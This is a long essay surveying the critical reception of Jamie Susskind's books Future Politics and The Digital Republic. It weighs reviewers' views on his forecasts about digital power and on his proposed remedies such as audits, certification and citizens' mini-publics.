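# How Jamie Susskind's Future Politics and The Digital Republic Were Received

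## What do the two books argue, and who reviewed them?

Jamie Susskind is a British barrister who studied history and politics at Oxford and has held fellowships at Harvard and Cambridge. He has written two books on digital technology and political power. Oxford University Press published *Future Politics: Living Together in a World Transformed by Tech* in September 2018. Bloomsbury published *The Digital Republic: On Freedom and Democracy in the 21st Century* in Britain in June 2022, and Pegasus published it in the United States in July.

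Reviewers generally received both books well. Those who had doubts about *Future Politics* mostly thought that Susskind forecast too boldly or said too little about remedies. *The Digital Republic* proposes many remedies, and some reviewers doubted that those remedies would work. A few also questioned the republican philosophy behind the second book.

### *Future Politics*

Susskind bases *Future Politics* on a forecast that digital systems will take on more and more tasks once thought to need human creativity, spread from screens into furniture, clothes, buildings and even the body, and record a growing share of what people do, say and feel. He calls the resulting society the digital lifeworld. In a review of the book, Robin Luke Varghese (2026) points out that the word "lifeworld" comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Husserl used it for the everyday world as people live in it before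 they stop to reflect.

In Carnegie Council's *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018), a podcast interview, Susskind said he was concerned with the period before superintelligent machines, when particular people still control the technology. He sorts the power those people hold over everyone else into three kinds.

Force limits what people can do. Susskind's usual example is a self-driving car that will not exceed the speed limit or park illegally, so its passenger cannot choose to break the law and risk the fine, as an ordinary driver can. Scrutiny is the power to watch. People discipline themselves when they know that someone is watching, and the data collected about them make them easier to influence later. Here Susskind mentions Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that aimed political messages at individual American voters. Perception-control is the power to filter what people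 see of the world, which the owners of search engines and news feeds have. He compares it to running a meeting, where the surest way to prevent a change is to keep it off the agenda.

Susskind expects all this power to collect over time in the hands of the state and the large technology companies, hence the book's slogan, "the digital is political". In the twentieth century, he says, people argued about how much of collective life the state should determine and how much they should leave to the market and civil society. Now they need to argue about how far powerful digital systems should direct it, and on what terms. He concludes that antitrust regulators are badly placed to deal with the technology companies, because the law they apply covers markets and not forms of power, as Clara Hendrickson explains in Boston Review's *Future Politics*.

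The middle of the book takes up liberty, democracy and justice. On liberty, Susskind compares five positions, which Varghese lists:

- digital libertarianism, on which freedom begins where technology ends;
- digital liberalism, which asks engineers to design technology so that it leaves individuals free;
- digital confederalism, on which people are free if they can choose between one system and another;
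- digital paternalism, which would use technology to protect people from the consequences of their own actions;
- digital republicanism, on which nobody should be subject to the arbitrary power of those who control digital technology.

He sides with the last, which became the central idea of the second book. The chapters on democracy range from direct voting to the possibility of leaving some decisions to artificial intelligence. Those on justice cover the algorithms that companies use to allocate jobs and credit, and how algorithms rank people and give or deny them social standing.

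Susskind leaves his remedies to the last of the six parts of *Future Politics*, which has only two chapters, according to the contents list on Oxford University Press' page for the book. In that part, he calls for transparency and for a new separation of powers that would stop any one company or government from monopolising the technologies of force, scrutiny and perception-control. He warns readers not to expect specific regulatory proposals.

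### *The Digital Republic*

The Digital Republic, the second book, contains Susskind's specific proposals. It criticizes what he calls market individualism, the view that individual choice and competition are enough to keep technology companies in check. On this view, a user who dislikes a company's terms can refuse them and go elsewhere.

Susskind thinks this freedom to refuse is mostly a fiction. People click "I agree" under documents tens of pages long that they have not read, and he says meaningful consent would be impossible even if they were all trained lawyers who enjoyed reading such things. He calls this the consent trap. He also argues that the internet has plenty of law, most of it weak, and calls it the "Mild West" rather than the Wild West people commonly picture. According to The Irish Times' review of *The Digital Republic* (2022), he thinks these weak rules help the biggest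 companies, which can afford the lawyers to comply with them when small competitors cannot.

Susskind proposes replacing market individualism with a version of republicanism. Here the word refers to a tradition of political thought, running from Greece and Rome through revolutionary France and America, that treats domination as the central evil. It doesn't refer to the US Republican Party or to abolishing monarchies. Domination means being subject to another's unaccountable power, even if that power is never used badly. In the standard example, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because nothing prevents the master from mistreating the slave. Su-ming Khoo's review of *The Digital Republic* traces Susskind's version to Philip Pettit, the best-known living theorist of republican freedom.

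On this view, a technology company that decides what hundreds of millions of people read dominates them even if it decides well. So Susskind's republicans object to anyone having Mark Zuckerberg's power, rather than to Zuckerberg in particular, and they would not be satisfied if better people ran the industry.

The book has 39 chapters in ten parts, according to the table of contents that the Czech catalogue Obálky knih reproduces. The first 17 chapters describe the problem, and the remaining 22 set out what to do about it, from general principles to the governance of social media.

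Susskind's proposal for deliberative mini-publics drew the most comment. A mini-public is a small, representative group of citizens who hear from experts, discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Susskind cites a well-known example, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly. He would use such groups widely, even on questions as technical as how to tax data processing.

Tech tribunals are a separate idea, although The Irish Times seems to treat the two as one. They have their own chapter in a later part of the book, "Counterpower", next to one on collective enforcement. In British legal usage, a tribunal hears disputes, usually less formally than a court, and does not make policy.

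Susskind also proposes certification, in which a public body would review some digital products before their release. Adam Cohen, in *Bringing the Internet under control*, the syndicated text of his New York Times review, compares this to the way the US Food and Drug Administration clears medicines. For products already in use, Susskind wants audits of algorithms and company procedures, and one chapter proposes "A New Inspectorate". In his 2018 interview with Carnegie Council, he had presented audits as one option among many. A trusted outsider would examine an algorithm without publishing it, then certify that it met some standard, such as non-discrimination, much as an accountant signs off a set of books.

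Finally, Susskind suggests that platform moderators have their own duties, set out in checklists, and face disciplinary procedures that could end in a fine or disqualification. The book also has chapters on a duty of openness, antitrust and international cooperation.

### The reviews

British newspapers covered *Future Politics* widely. The Australian bookshop Abbey's has a page for the book with excerpts from reviews by Rafael Behr in The Guardian, Nick Cohen in The Observer, Bryan Appleyard in The Sunday Times and Tim Stanley in The Telegraph. Paschal Donohoe, then Ireland's finance minister, wrote about it in The Irish Times. The bookshop's excerpts are all favourable, as one would expect in sales material, but some longer reviews were also warm. David Patrikarakos called the book "rigorous and thoughtful" in *Digital Dystopia?*, a Literary Review piece that also covered Jamie Bartlett's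 book on technology and democracy, published the same year. Bartlett's own review of Susskind, *Future Politics by Jamie Susskind* in the Catholic Herald, was warmer still.

Online reviewers were more critical of the forecasting. Popular Science Books' review of *Future Politics* (2018) was mixed, and Open Letters Review's *Future Politics by Jamie Susskind* said any such attempt to project the future was doomed. Scholarly reviews came later. Richard W. Coughlin's review, *Future Politics* (2019), appeared on the website E-International Relations five months after the book was published, and Varghese's appeared in the journal Philosophy in Review in May 2026, more than seven years after publication. Varghese's review is favourable but finds the remedies thin.

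*The Digital Republic* divided reviewers more. The editors of Lit Hub's Book Marks, who collect reviews, grade each one and work out an overall rating, rated the book "Positive" based on seven reviews. They graded John Naughton's review in The Observer as a rave, Charles Arthur's in The Guardian as a pan and Ian Leslie's in The Times as mixed. They graded the other four as positive: Cohen's, Thomas J. Davis's in Library Journal, Hendrickson's in Boston Review and an unsigned notice in Kirkus.

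The last of these is misplaced, because Hendrickson was reviewing *Future Politics*. Her article's heading names that book and its publisher, and the sentences that the aggregator quotes under *The Digital Republic* come from her article. Book Marks' *Clara Hendrickson* page lists the review twice, once under the wrong book. Without it, the tally is six reviews, of which one is a rave, three are positive, one is mixed and one is a pan. "Positive" is still a reasonable label, but two of the three positive reviews are short notices in trade publications read mainly by librarians and booksellers. The full-length newspaper reviews in the tally are more evenly split, with The Observer and The New York Times favourable, The Guardian unfavourable and The Times in between. For comparison, the aggregator rates *Future Politics* "Good" based on four reviews, according to the bookseller Tertulia's *Future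 Politics* page.

The count leaves out several reviews. The Irish Times reviewed the book enthusiastically on 9 July 2022 and told Irish politicians to read it before going further with their own legislation. David Anderson reviewed it for Literary Review in *Rousing the Weary Giants*. Joshua Huminski's *Federalist Papers for a Digital World*, in Diplomatic Courier, was admiring with one large reservation. The IET, a British engineering institution, published a short account, *Book review*, on its website. Khoo, a sociologist at the University of Galway, was the least favourable of this group and told readers in development education to start with other books.

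The Financial Times item cited in publicity for *The Digital Republic* was most likely a preview of the year's forthcoming titles rather than a review. On its page for the American edition, Simon & Schuster calls the book a Financial Times "Book to Read" in 2022 and quotes two sentences from the paper. The first is a general remark that what to do with Big Tech is an enduring question. The second describes the book as a primer on how law and governance could reshape the industry, without judging it. The label predates the book's publication. NetGalley's listing, which offered advance copies to reviewers and closed on publication day, already had "A Financial Times highlight for 2022" across the top.

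The Financial Times's wording also seems borrowed. The one phrase it puts in quotation marks, "the unaccountable power of digital technology", also appears in the publisher's blurb on that listing. Much of the rest of that second sentence resembles an endorsement by Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which Abbey's page for *The Digital Republic* prints alongside it. No full Financial Times review of either book has turned up.

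### Quotations, prizes and endorsements

Simon & Schuster quotes Cohen's review selectively. Cohen wrote that Susskind offers well-constructed solutions, "though some are more practical than others", but the publisher puts a full stop after "solutions". It then adds compliments from later in the review without ellipses, and omits the paragraphs in which Cohen called one proposal a political non-starter in America and doubted another.

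The publisher's page also cuts short its quotation from the journal Science, ending with the statement that Susskind "rightly emphasizes the need to avoid technological domination". In the journal, the same sentence continues with the complaint that he sometimes plays down people's positive power to experiment with different ways of living. The publisher quotes "a breath of fresh air" from Diplomatic Courier but omits Huminski's objection that the plan is divorced from political reality.

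None of the three reviewers disliked the book, but the excerpts leave out the criticism that came with the praise. This matters most for The Economist, which the publisher quotes as calling the book "A wise manifesto for digital democracy". That phrase may fairly summarize the magazine's view, or criticism may have followed it too.

The Bookseller's *Susskind to receive Estoril Global Issues Distinguished Book Prize* reported in May 2019 that *Future Politics* had won the €15,000 award. The panel included Matthew Kaminski, global editor of Politico. Oxford's Refugee Studies Centre published the five-book shortlist, which included well-known competitors such as Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt's book on how democracies die. The Evening Standard and Prospect both named *Future Politics* a book of the year. Winning a prize against other books is some evidence of quality, but little evidence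 of which arguments in the book hold up.

Endorsements are weaker evidence than reviews. A reviewer writes for an editor and is free to pan the book, as Arthur did. An endorser usually writes for the cover at the publisher's request, and the publisher has no reason to print a reservation. The endorser and the author often know each other, too. Tony Blair, for whom Susskind had worked in 2008, praised *The Digital Republic*. Pettit, who did most to revive the kind of republicanism that *Future Politics* takes up, called that book a must-read. Susskind's brother, the economist Daniel Susskind, picked *Future Politics* for a list on the future of work on the recommendations site Five Books.

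Simon & Schuster's page for *The Digital Republic* quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig calling Susskind "that rare soul who understands both" politics and technology, but Lessig wrote the line about *Future Politics*.

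## What did reviewers make of Future Politics?

Most reviewers admired the range of *Future Politics*. Rafael Behr, in The Guardian, called it "an impressive feat of intellectual organization", and Abbey's also quotes him as calling the clarity of the writing "a formidable achievement". Patrikarakos explained that Susskind wanted to combine technology with political theory because, like the novelist C. P. Snow in the 1950s, he laments a gulf between the arts and the sciences. On this account, engineers build systems without being trained to think about the social consequences, while political theorists know too little about the systems to see what is changing.

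Jamie Bartlett, in the Catholic Herald, admitted he was struggling to find faults. He liked the chapters on power best, especially the discussion of code that makes it impossible to break a rule, such as a digital currency that takes tax from self-employed people the moment they earn anything. Bartlett pointed out that people who can't disobey may not develop moral character, because doing good is only a choice if they could also do something bad. His one quibble was that Susskind retells some familiar stories, such as those about Google's autocomplete suggestions. Bartlett's praise should count for somewhat less because he had just published his own book arguing that the internet was killing democracy, and so was already inclined to agree.

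Reviewers disagreed about the writing. Behr found it succinct, whereas Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book for Popular Science Books, thought a third of the length would have been enough. Susskind (2018) has 366 pages before the notes. Clegg also disliked Susskind's habit of naming everything, citing the book's five kinds of democracy: direct, deliberative, wiki, data and AI democracy. He may have a point about the last three, but direct and deliberative democracy were already standard terms in political theory.

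### Speculation

Clegg thought the opening forecasts were the weakest part of the book. He doubted that many people would soon buy the things Susskind describes, though he didn't dispute that engineers could build them. He pointed out that builders already know how to make houses with no net carbon emissions, but that such houses will take decades or even centuries to become the norm because they cost too much and most existing housing would have to be replaced. He expected fridges that restock themselves to spread slowly too, because they are expensive and most people like to buy things when they want them.

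Patrikarakos was more impressed by the speed of change. He agreed with Susskind that much of digital technology develops exponentially, so society is always behind. Both reviewers could be right, since computers can improve quickly while people replace their cars and houses slowly. But Susskind's theory depends on adoption, because a car that can't exceed the speed limit has no power over people who never ride in one.

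Clegg also used self-driving cars as an example. He expected them to be very expensive at first, and thought most people would take a long time to trust them. He foresaw political trouble even if they cut deaths on the world's roads from a million to 250,000, because the families of the dead would blame the technology, while the 750,000 people saved would be hypothetical.

Clegg has been right so far about the pace of adoption, since self-driving cars are still far from common. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo, the American robotaxi company, was then giving more than half a million rides a week. Other companies also run driverless taxis, some of them in China. But Waymo's latest safety analysis covers about 270 million driverless miles, while Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year.

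His political point also looks fairly good. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California barred them from freeways that month anyway, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Its good average record did not protect it when its cars made mistakes that people could see. Clegg was less right about cost, because he assumed people would have to buy the cars, whereas robotaxi passengers pay only for the ride.

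The freeway incident is also awkward for Susskind, because the technology has turned out to be less orderly than his account of force suggests. In 2018 he told Carnegie Council that a self-driving car would pull over automatically for the police. He was imagining code that enforces the law perfectly, and he worried about the freedom people would lose. A car that tries to drive around the police raises the more ordinary worry that a company's code may break the law with a passenger inside. The passenger has little control in either case, so Susskind's wider argument about power survives.

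How wrong the forecast was depends on its date. In Centre for Public Impact's *A conversation with Jamie Susskind on the tech revolution* (2018), Susskind said he tried to focus on what might happen ten years ahead, so that the discussion wouldn't only be about Facebook, Google or Twitter. He went on to mention "the next 10 or 20 years". Most people will almost certainly still be driving their own cars in 2028, at the end of the first ten. In Democracy Paradox's *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology* (2023), he said only that he doubted people would still drive "in the long run", which is a much safer claim. His forecast about increasingly capable systems has been more accurate. Software that could hold a conversation or write a passable essay was a curiosity in 2018 and is now in everyday use.

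Susskind's argument about force doesn't depend on self-driving cars. In the Democracy Paradox interview he used two examples that already existed. One was a rented film, which disappears from the customer's device when the rental ends, whereas a library fines people who return a book late. The other was from shortly before the 2020 American election, when Twitter users could not send tweets linking to a New York Post article about Hunter Biden. Slow adoption therefore damages the opening chapters more than the political theory that follows. Clegg came close to saying this when he ended by calling the book important because social networks and search engines already have the power that Susskind describes.

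Steve Donoghue, in Open Letters Review, made the more general objection that nobody can do this kind of forecasting, since nobody 15 years earlier could have imagined the present. According to Clegg, Susskind admits that his predictions will almost certainly be wrong but argues that people should examine the possible consequences anyway. Donoghue partly accepted this argument, suggesting that enough failed forecasts might help people avoid the worst futures.

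This defence is reasonable but incomplete. Lawmakers can usefully decide whether a car should ever be able to break the speed limit without knowing when such cars will be common. But they also need some idea of the timing to decide which problems to deal with first, and admitting that all the predictions may be wrong doesn't give them one.

Robin Luke Varghese, who reviewed the book in 2026, thought that events had confirmed much of it. He cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the privacy risks of Aadhaar (India's biometric identity system) and misinformation on WhatsApp. These examples are weaker than his conclusion, because Susskind described the problems well but didn't predict them. The Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018, six months before the book came out, and Indians were already arguing about the other two. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 would have been a better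 example, because it gave one man control of a platform where much political debate took place.

### Remedies

One complaint was that the book is short of remedies. Shepherd Express, which called *Future Politics* one of the most frightening books of 2018, remarked that the shortest portion of a long book was about solutions. The last part is indeed the shortest, at 22 pages, less than half the length of any other. Five of those pages belong to a closing chapter called "Post-Politics", which leaves 17 for transparency and the new separation of powers.

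The blogger Quippe enjoyed the book and liked Susskind's suggestion of an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for algorithms, but found the book "light on solutions". Quippe's sharper criticism was that Susskind says too little about lobbying. Google had just used its own reach to campaign against new European copyright rules. Companies that can do this could use the powers over perception that the book describes to resist any serious remedy.

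Boston Review quotes Susskind's warning that the book "isn't intended to offer specific regulatory proposals". He told the Centre for Public Impact that he was reluctant to give a definitive blueprint because technological change comes before ideological change, which comes before regulatory change. In Truthout's *The Age of Technology Requires Us All to Reimagine Politics*, he added that regulation could be futile or even counterproductive if lawmakers didn't understand what they were regulating. He said they didn't need to be engineers, but many politicians were behind on the basics.

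That is a fair excuse for not drafting legislation, but a worse one for leaving his proposed remedies vague. Varghese thought transparency and the separation of powers were good slogans that lacked detail. How can anyone make an algorithm transparent if it is too complex for people to understand? And who would enforce a separation of powers against companies that operate beyond any single state's jurisdiction?

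Susskind had part of an answer on transparency in 2018, when he discussed audits with Carnegie Council. An auditor can check whether an algorithm turns down more women than men for a loan without being able to explain every decision it makes. Five years later, he told Democracy Paradox that a company facing a credible allegation of discrimination should have to prove that its system complies with the law, and should not be able to plead that the system is too opaque to tell. This would give companies a reason to build algorithms they can defend, though it wouldn't make the algorithms any easier to understand.

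Susskind has mostly answered questions about jurisdiction by pointing to the size of the European and American markets. In Bristol Ideas' *Jamie Susskind In conversation with Andrew Kelly* (2022), he compared technology rules to California's emission standards, which led German carmakers to change their products. This answer is plausible for California or the European Union, but a small country that wants stricter rules than its neighbours has less leverage over companies.

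Paschal Donohoe's review in The Irish Times contradicts these critics less than it first seems to. He wrote that new frameworks were needed to protect individual rights, like those that already existed for personal data, and that the book "excels in suggesting such approaches". But the approaches he went on to name were direct democracy, deliberative democracy and data democracy, which are ways for citizens to make decisions, not proposals for what a government should do about a search engine.

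*The Digital Republic* contains far more proposals, but Susskind's interviews don't establish that he wrote it to answer this complaint. In Mishcon de Reya's *In conversation with Jamie Susskind* (2022), an event at a London law firm, he said he wanted to identify a system of laws under which technology would strengthen democracy and freedom. In Digital Trends' *The world needs a better way to regulate Big Tech's unchecked power*, he said he was trying to work out where that power comes from and how to make it accountable. He told Bristol Ideas that he wanted to get away from passing a new law every time something went wrong, and to help start a debate between political philosophies.

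Susskind did not say in any of these three conversations that critics of the first book had prompted the second. When Andrew Kelly, who had also interviewed him about *Future Politics*, brought that book up, Susskind talked about the need for academic disciplines to work together. The second book does fill the gap, and he may well have had the reviews in mind, but it could equally be the obvious next step for a barrister who had finished describing the problem.

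### What the theory leaves out

Richard W. Coughlin found Susskind's account of technological power compelling but thought it ignored some important things, including rivalry between states. Coughlin pointed out that digital systems depend on satellites, which states are developing weapons to destroy. A theory of politics in the digital lifeworld should therefore address international relations.

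The book has little to offer on relations between states. None of its 20 chapters is about them, and the chapter on what Susskind calls the supercharged state concerns a government's power over its own citizens. The reviewers at Wavell Room, a British military website, did find useful material on the automation and privatisation of military force. They also took from the book the idea that states might stop being the dominant political powers, but were left asking how a national military would operate in such a world.

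The omission also matters for Susskind's remedies. A government that fears a rival country's technology has a reason to leave its own largest companies alone or to take over their power, and a separation of powers is meant to prevent both. Susskind later told Bristol Ideas that the arguments in his second book apply only to democracies with the rule of law. That limit is sensible, but democracies still have to deal with China and Russia.

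Coughlin also complained that Susskind has no account of nature. Building digital systems into everything takes metals and energy, and Coughlin sees this as part of a capitalist economy that is already damaging the environment it depends on. Susskind forecasts computers in furniture, clothes and buildings, and whether there is enough electricity for all this, and who pays for it, are political questions too. This weakens a defence he could offer, that he was writing about power between people and that no book can cover everything.

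Coughlin's most interesting criticism was that Susskind wrote as if the future were pulling the present towards it, and so paid too little attention to conflicts already under way. Susskind addresses his readers as a general "you" rather than as members of particular classes or groups with their own struggles. As a result, Coughlin said, the book reduces political change to people deciding to be less apathetic, without explaining why they are apathetic or what would make them stop.

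Susskind does write about groups that stand to lose. His chapters on justice cover biased algorithms, technological unemployment and the concentration of wealth, and Coughlin himself thought the economic argument could help revive politics. But describing who loses doesn't explain how they might win, and Susskind's 2018 interviews suggest that Coughlin was right about this. When the Centre for Public Impact asked him how to get citizens engaged, he said "the trite answer" was to write books and articles and hope that people read them. He hoped that politicians would lead and companies would respond, but he didn't mention trade unions or any other organisation through which people might put pressure on them.

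By Coughlin's account, *Future Politics* asks citizens to become more capable with digital systems so that they can take part in decisions about them. Susskind seems to have changed his view since then. In 2022 he told Digital Trends that there were "very few" steps individuals could take. He called it nonsense to think that people could protect themselves by being more tech-savvy, and said that the law would have to protect them. This is more realistic about individuals, although someone still has to get the law passed.

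In Boston Review, Clara Hendrickson called the book remarkably comprehensive and shared Susskind's concern about the power of technology companies, but she objected to the book's slogan. Susskind had predicted that these companies would present themselves primarily as profit-seeking businesses, while she thought they much preferred to look like public benefactors. Mark Zuckerberg had described Facebook as "more like a government than a traditional company", and Airbnb's head of policy said it was "democratizing capitalism". When New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars, Lyft objected that communities of colour would struggle to get a ride.

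Hendrickson argued that this civic image had protected the companies from scrutiny by hiding which effects come from the technology and which come from the business model. Ride-hailing apps don't have to underpay drivers. YouTube's autoplay led viewers to extremist videos because the company sells their attention to advertisers, not because recommendation algorithms must work that way. Critics who also insist that these are no ordinary companies may be helping them avoid the rules that ordinary companies follow.

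She was right about how the companies talk, and Susskind soon said much the same. In October 2018 he told the Centre for Public Impact that technology firms had begun to adopt a civic role, and that they would be wise to accept the transparency and accountability expected of political bodies. For Susskind, calling a company political is a reason to demand more of it. But a company can welcome being called political and still ignore his advice, and he says little in the first book about how to prevent that.

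He also agrees with Hendrickson about business models more than her review suggests. In the same interview he said that people had expected the internet to spread power, but that it concentrated power instead because of the economic system in which it emerged. He doesn't offer a way to tell which problems need new political ideas and which only need ordinary law to be enforced. A driver's low pay looks like a matter for employment law, but Twitter's power to stop its users from sharing a newspaper article is harder to address through ordinary law, and Susskind's slogan is more useful there.

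## Could the proposals in The Digital Republic work?

Adam Cohen, reviewing *The Digital Republic* in the New York Times, liked it mainly for its solutions, which he thought were the most important part. He complained that everyone talks about the dangers of the internet while almost nobody suggests what to do about them. Library Journal called the proposals a "robust but admitted patchwork", and the IET described the book as a framework better equipped to hold technology companies to account.

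### Certification, audits and rules for systems

Cohen thought audits and pre-market certification could do a lot of good. He compared audits to inspections of industrial plants and suggested that certifiers might consider both whether a product complied with the law and how well it fitted community values.

Checking for compliance is practical, at least for some products. As Susskind told Democracy Paradox, a regulator could look for discrimination in a recruitment system's results before approving it. No similar test is possible for community values, because people disagree about them. A regulator that could keep a product off the market for offending those values would also have much of the arbitrary power that Susskind wants to take away from companies.

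The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug stays the same after approval, whereas companies change their software all the time. An official who approved a news feed in January might know little about how it works in June. Susskind partly allows for this by proposing inspections of products already in use and licensing only "certain products". Certification makes most sense for a short list of systems that can do serious harm as soon as they are released.

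Ian Leslie, who reviewed the book for The Times, thought Susskind gave too little weight to the risk that regulation entrenches big companies, because start-ups can't afford compliance officers. Susskind makes the same complaint about the weak rules that already exist, so he can hardly dismiss it when it is made about stronger ones. He told Bristol Ideas that regulation often produces innovation, since companies compete to beat a minimum standard, and that common European data rules make it easier for businesses in different countries to deal with each other. Neither benefit helps a very small company do the compliance work. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU.

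Another strength, according to the Irish Times, is that Susskind would regulate systems and risks instead of content. He gave Bristol Ideas the example of a law requiring social media platforms to have "adequate systems" for removing misinformation about vaccines. The platform would choose the methods, and a regulator would judge whether they were adequate. Susskind admitted that the test is vague but said that the law is full of vague tests, which become more precise over time.

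Susskind's system of oversight keeps officials away from individual posts, which is an advantage. But somebody still has to decide what counts as misinformation about vaccines before anyone can judge whether a platform removes enough of it. Joshua Huminski made this objection in Diplomatic Courier. He found the system interesting but thought it avoided the question of how to determine what is true when people agree so little about it.

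The Irish Times appears to confuse tech tribunals with citizens' assemblies, which obscures a useful part of the scheme. An assembly can recommend a policy on automated lending, but it can't help someone whose mortgage application an algorithm has rejected. Susskind told Digital Trends that he wanted individuals and regulators to be able to contest algorithms that distribute mortgages, jobs, housing or loans, and they would presumably do so in a tribunal.

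Some reviewers thought the proposals were too ambitious, but Richard Thompson, a Goodreads reviewer who agreed with the book's philosophy, found its remedies a retread of the Progressive Era, the American reform movement of the early twentieth century. He wanted people to build better technology and online communities as well as pass laws. He is right that standards, inspectors and antitrust are old ideas, but governments already use them to regulate businesses such as restaurants and pharmacies. That makes them easier to defend against the charge of idealism than mini-publics, which are much less familiar.

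### The dispute over mini-publics

Cohen joked that he had started looking at his fellow subway passengers and wondering how they would do at writing policy on taxing data processing, but they should be compared with the politicians who write tax policy now, most of whom aren't experts either. Huminski points out that many American legislators don't even use email. Legislators manage because officials brief them and draft the text, and members of a mini-public would have expert help too.

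Susskind told Bristol Ideas that a mini-public might have five members or 500 and might last a weekend or six months. The organisers would set rules that let everyone speak and encourage them to listen. He said the evidence showed that mini-publics had a high degree of success with difficult social and political problems, and mentioned Ireland's use of an assembly on abortion.

Most adults have thought about the moral question of abortion, however, while few have a view on how to define a taxable unit of data. The Irish Times reported Susskind's view that citizens could set the limits of regulation in all but the most specialised technical areas. Drafting a data tax is probably one of the exceptions. Citizens could still say whether companies should pay for the data they collect and what the money should fund, and leave the definitions to tax officials.

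Citizens have some experience of helping with the drafting. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a 2025 collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes a chapter by Claudia Chwalisz on how the permanent Paris Citizens' Assembly moves from recommendations to implementation through collaborative drafting. In another chapter, Peter MacLeod draws lessons from Canadian citizens' assemblies on democratic expression, a subject much closer to Susskind's.

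Charles Arthur, in The Guardian, objected that mini-publics only postpone the problem. Once the citizens have finished, Arthur wrote, "you are back at the original choices: do nothing, legislate or regulate."

Whether he is right depends on how much power a mini-public would have, and accounts differ. David Wineberg, another Goodreads reviewer, understood that mini-publics could require a new law, call a referendum or ban a practice. Susskind described a weaker body to Bristol Ideas, one that would supplement the legislature without replacing it. *Overcoming digital threats to democracy*, Lydia Khalil's 2024 report for the Lowy Institute in Australia, also considers mini-publics as a way to inform regulation.

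Whether Cohen's or Arthur's objection applies therefore depends on how much power mini-publics have. If they can make binding decisions, they do more than cause delay, but Cohen has good reason to worry about who is writing the tax code. If they only advise, legislators can correct their mistakes, but Arthur is right that somebody else still has to choose.

But advice can make the choice easier. In 2017, Ireland's assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. Politicians and then voters still had to decide, as Arthur would predict, and in 2018 voters approved the change by about two to one. The assembly took time, but it showed nervous politicians what a group of ordinary people thought after hearing the arguments.

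Arthur's objection also fits some uses of mini-publics better than others. Susskind has already decided that governments should legislate and regulate, and much of the second half of his book is about how. He suggested one use to Bristol Ideas that would give a citizens' jury a definite question to answer. When one technology company wants to buy another, the jury might look at the facts alongside the lawyers and policymakers.

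Competition law is mostly about economic harm, so a jury that feared a company's political influence might have no legal ground for stopping a deal. Lawmakers would first have to widen antitrust law, which Susskind also proposes. He told Digital Trends that regulators should consider media diversity and the concentration of political and social power as well as price. Some of his proposals only work if lawmakers adopt others, which makes the scheme harder to introduce a piece at a time.

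Arthur is more convincing when he complains about missing detail. When an audience member at Mishcon de Reya asked whether the members of a mini-public would be anonymous, Susskind said they might need to be, to protect them from bribery, and that trying to influence them should probably be an offence. But he admitted that he hadn't given "an enormous amount of thought" to the overall legal framework. This is a large gap. He told Digital Trends that a new way of involving the people underpins everything else in his regime, and the chapter on mini-publics is in a part of the book called "Foundations of the Digital Republic".

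In the same answer, Susskind wondered about requiring people to attend a mini-public once a year. Britain has more than 50 million adults, so groups of 100 would mean over half a million mini-publics a year, each with its own experts and organisers. He was thinking aloud. Occasional juries on big questions would cost far less, but someone would have to decide which questions warrant one.

### Would user votes do better?

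As an alternative, Arthur suggested compulsory votes by users. His example was a December 2012 vote in which Facebook asked users to choose between its existing policies and a new set. Keeping the old policies would have let users continue voting on such changes, according to ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012).

In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Elliot Schrage (2012), Facebook's head of communications and policy, announced the result of a user vote on whether to keep the site's existing policies or adopt new ones. Of more than a billion users, 668,872 voted, a turnout that DW's *Facebook in the firing line* put at just under 0.07%. About 88% of voters wanted to keep the existing policies. But the vote was only advisory unless more than 30% of all users took part, which would have required about 300 million people, roughly 450 times as many as voted.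 Facebook adopted the new policies.

Facebook said it had told users about the vote by email and in their news feeds. The Oxford Internet Institute's *your voice your vote*, a post about an earlier Facebook vote in June 2012, had already called the process a farce. A day before that earlier vote closed, 290,000 people had voted. The post argued that Facebook had designed the 30% rule so that voters would never meet it.

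The example shows why a voluntary vote fails, which gives Arthur a reason to want a compulsory one. But compulsion would fix only the turnout. If Facebook locked people out of their accounts until they voted, many would click whichever button let them back in. A compulsory vote on a long privacy policy would come close to recreating Susskind's consent trap. In a mini-public, the members know what they are deciding, but most users have no say.

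A worldwide vote would also conflict with national law. Susskind told Bristol Ideas that French users should live under French rules about speech and Americans under American ones. On a platform with a billion users, users elsewhere would outvote the French.

The vote does support Susskind on one point, because Facebook's users needed enforceable rules more than they needed a higher turnout. Facebook wrote the question, set the threshold and ended the system when it no longer wanted it. A law could have made the result binding at a much lower turnout, and the users who voted would then have kept their rights.

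### Short chapters on a very large subject

Arthur compared the book's 41 chapters (including the introduction and conclusion) to "fun size" chocolate bars and thought many of the topics deserved more space. He wrote that choosing between ways of regulating technology companies would require examining in detail how the companies work and how each approach would affect them, which the book doesn't do. He was left suspecting that the problems might be insoluble.

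The table of contents in Obálky knih supports his point about length. The chapters average a little over seven pages. Mini-publics get ten pages, tech tribunals eight and certification six, while "A New Inspectorate" introduces a new public body in four. That is enough space to explain why inspectors are a good idea, but hardly enough to settle who appoints them, what they may demand from a company and who pays them.

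Huminski enjoyed the same short chapters and compared them to well-thought-out Twitter threads. Charlie Smith, on Goodreads, found them readable but said they left him to look up the full defence of each position in the sources Susskind cites. The notes run to about 75 pages and the bibliography to nearly 50 more. The sources may well provide serious support for each idea, but readers can't learn from them how Susskind would fit the ideas together.

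Leslie's main complaint was about scope. Technology is now part of almost everything, so he couldn't tell what Susskind wanted to regulate "other than, well, everything", and he found the book "piecemeal and slippery". Some chapters seemed to end before they got going, and he wasn't always sure how they connected. But he thought Susskind was worth taking seriously whenever he discussed a specific topic in depth.

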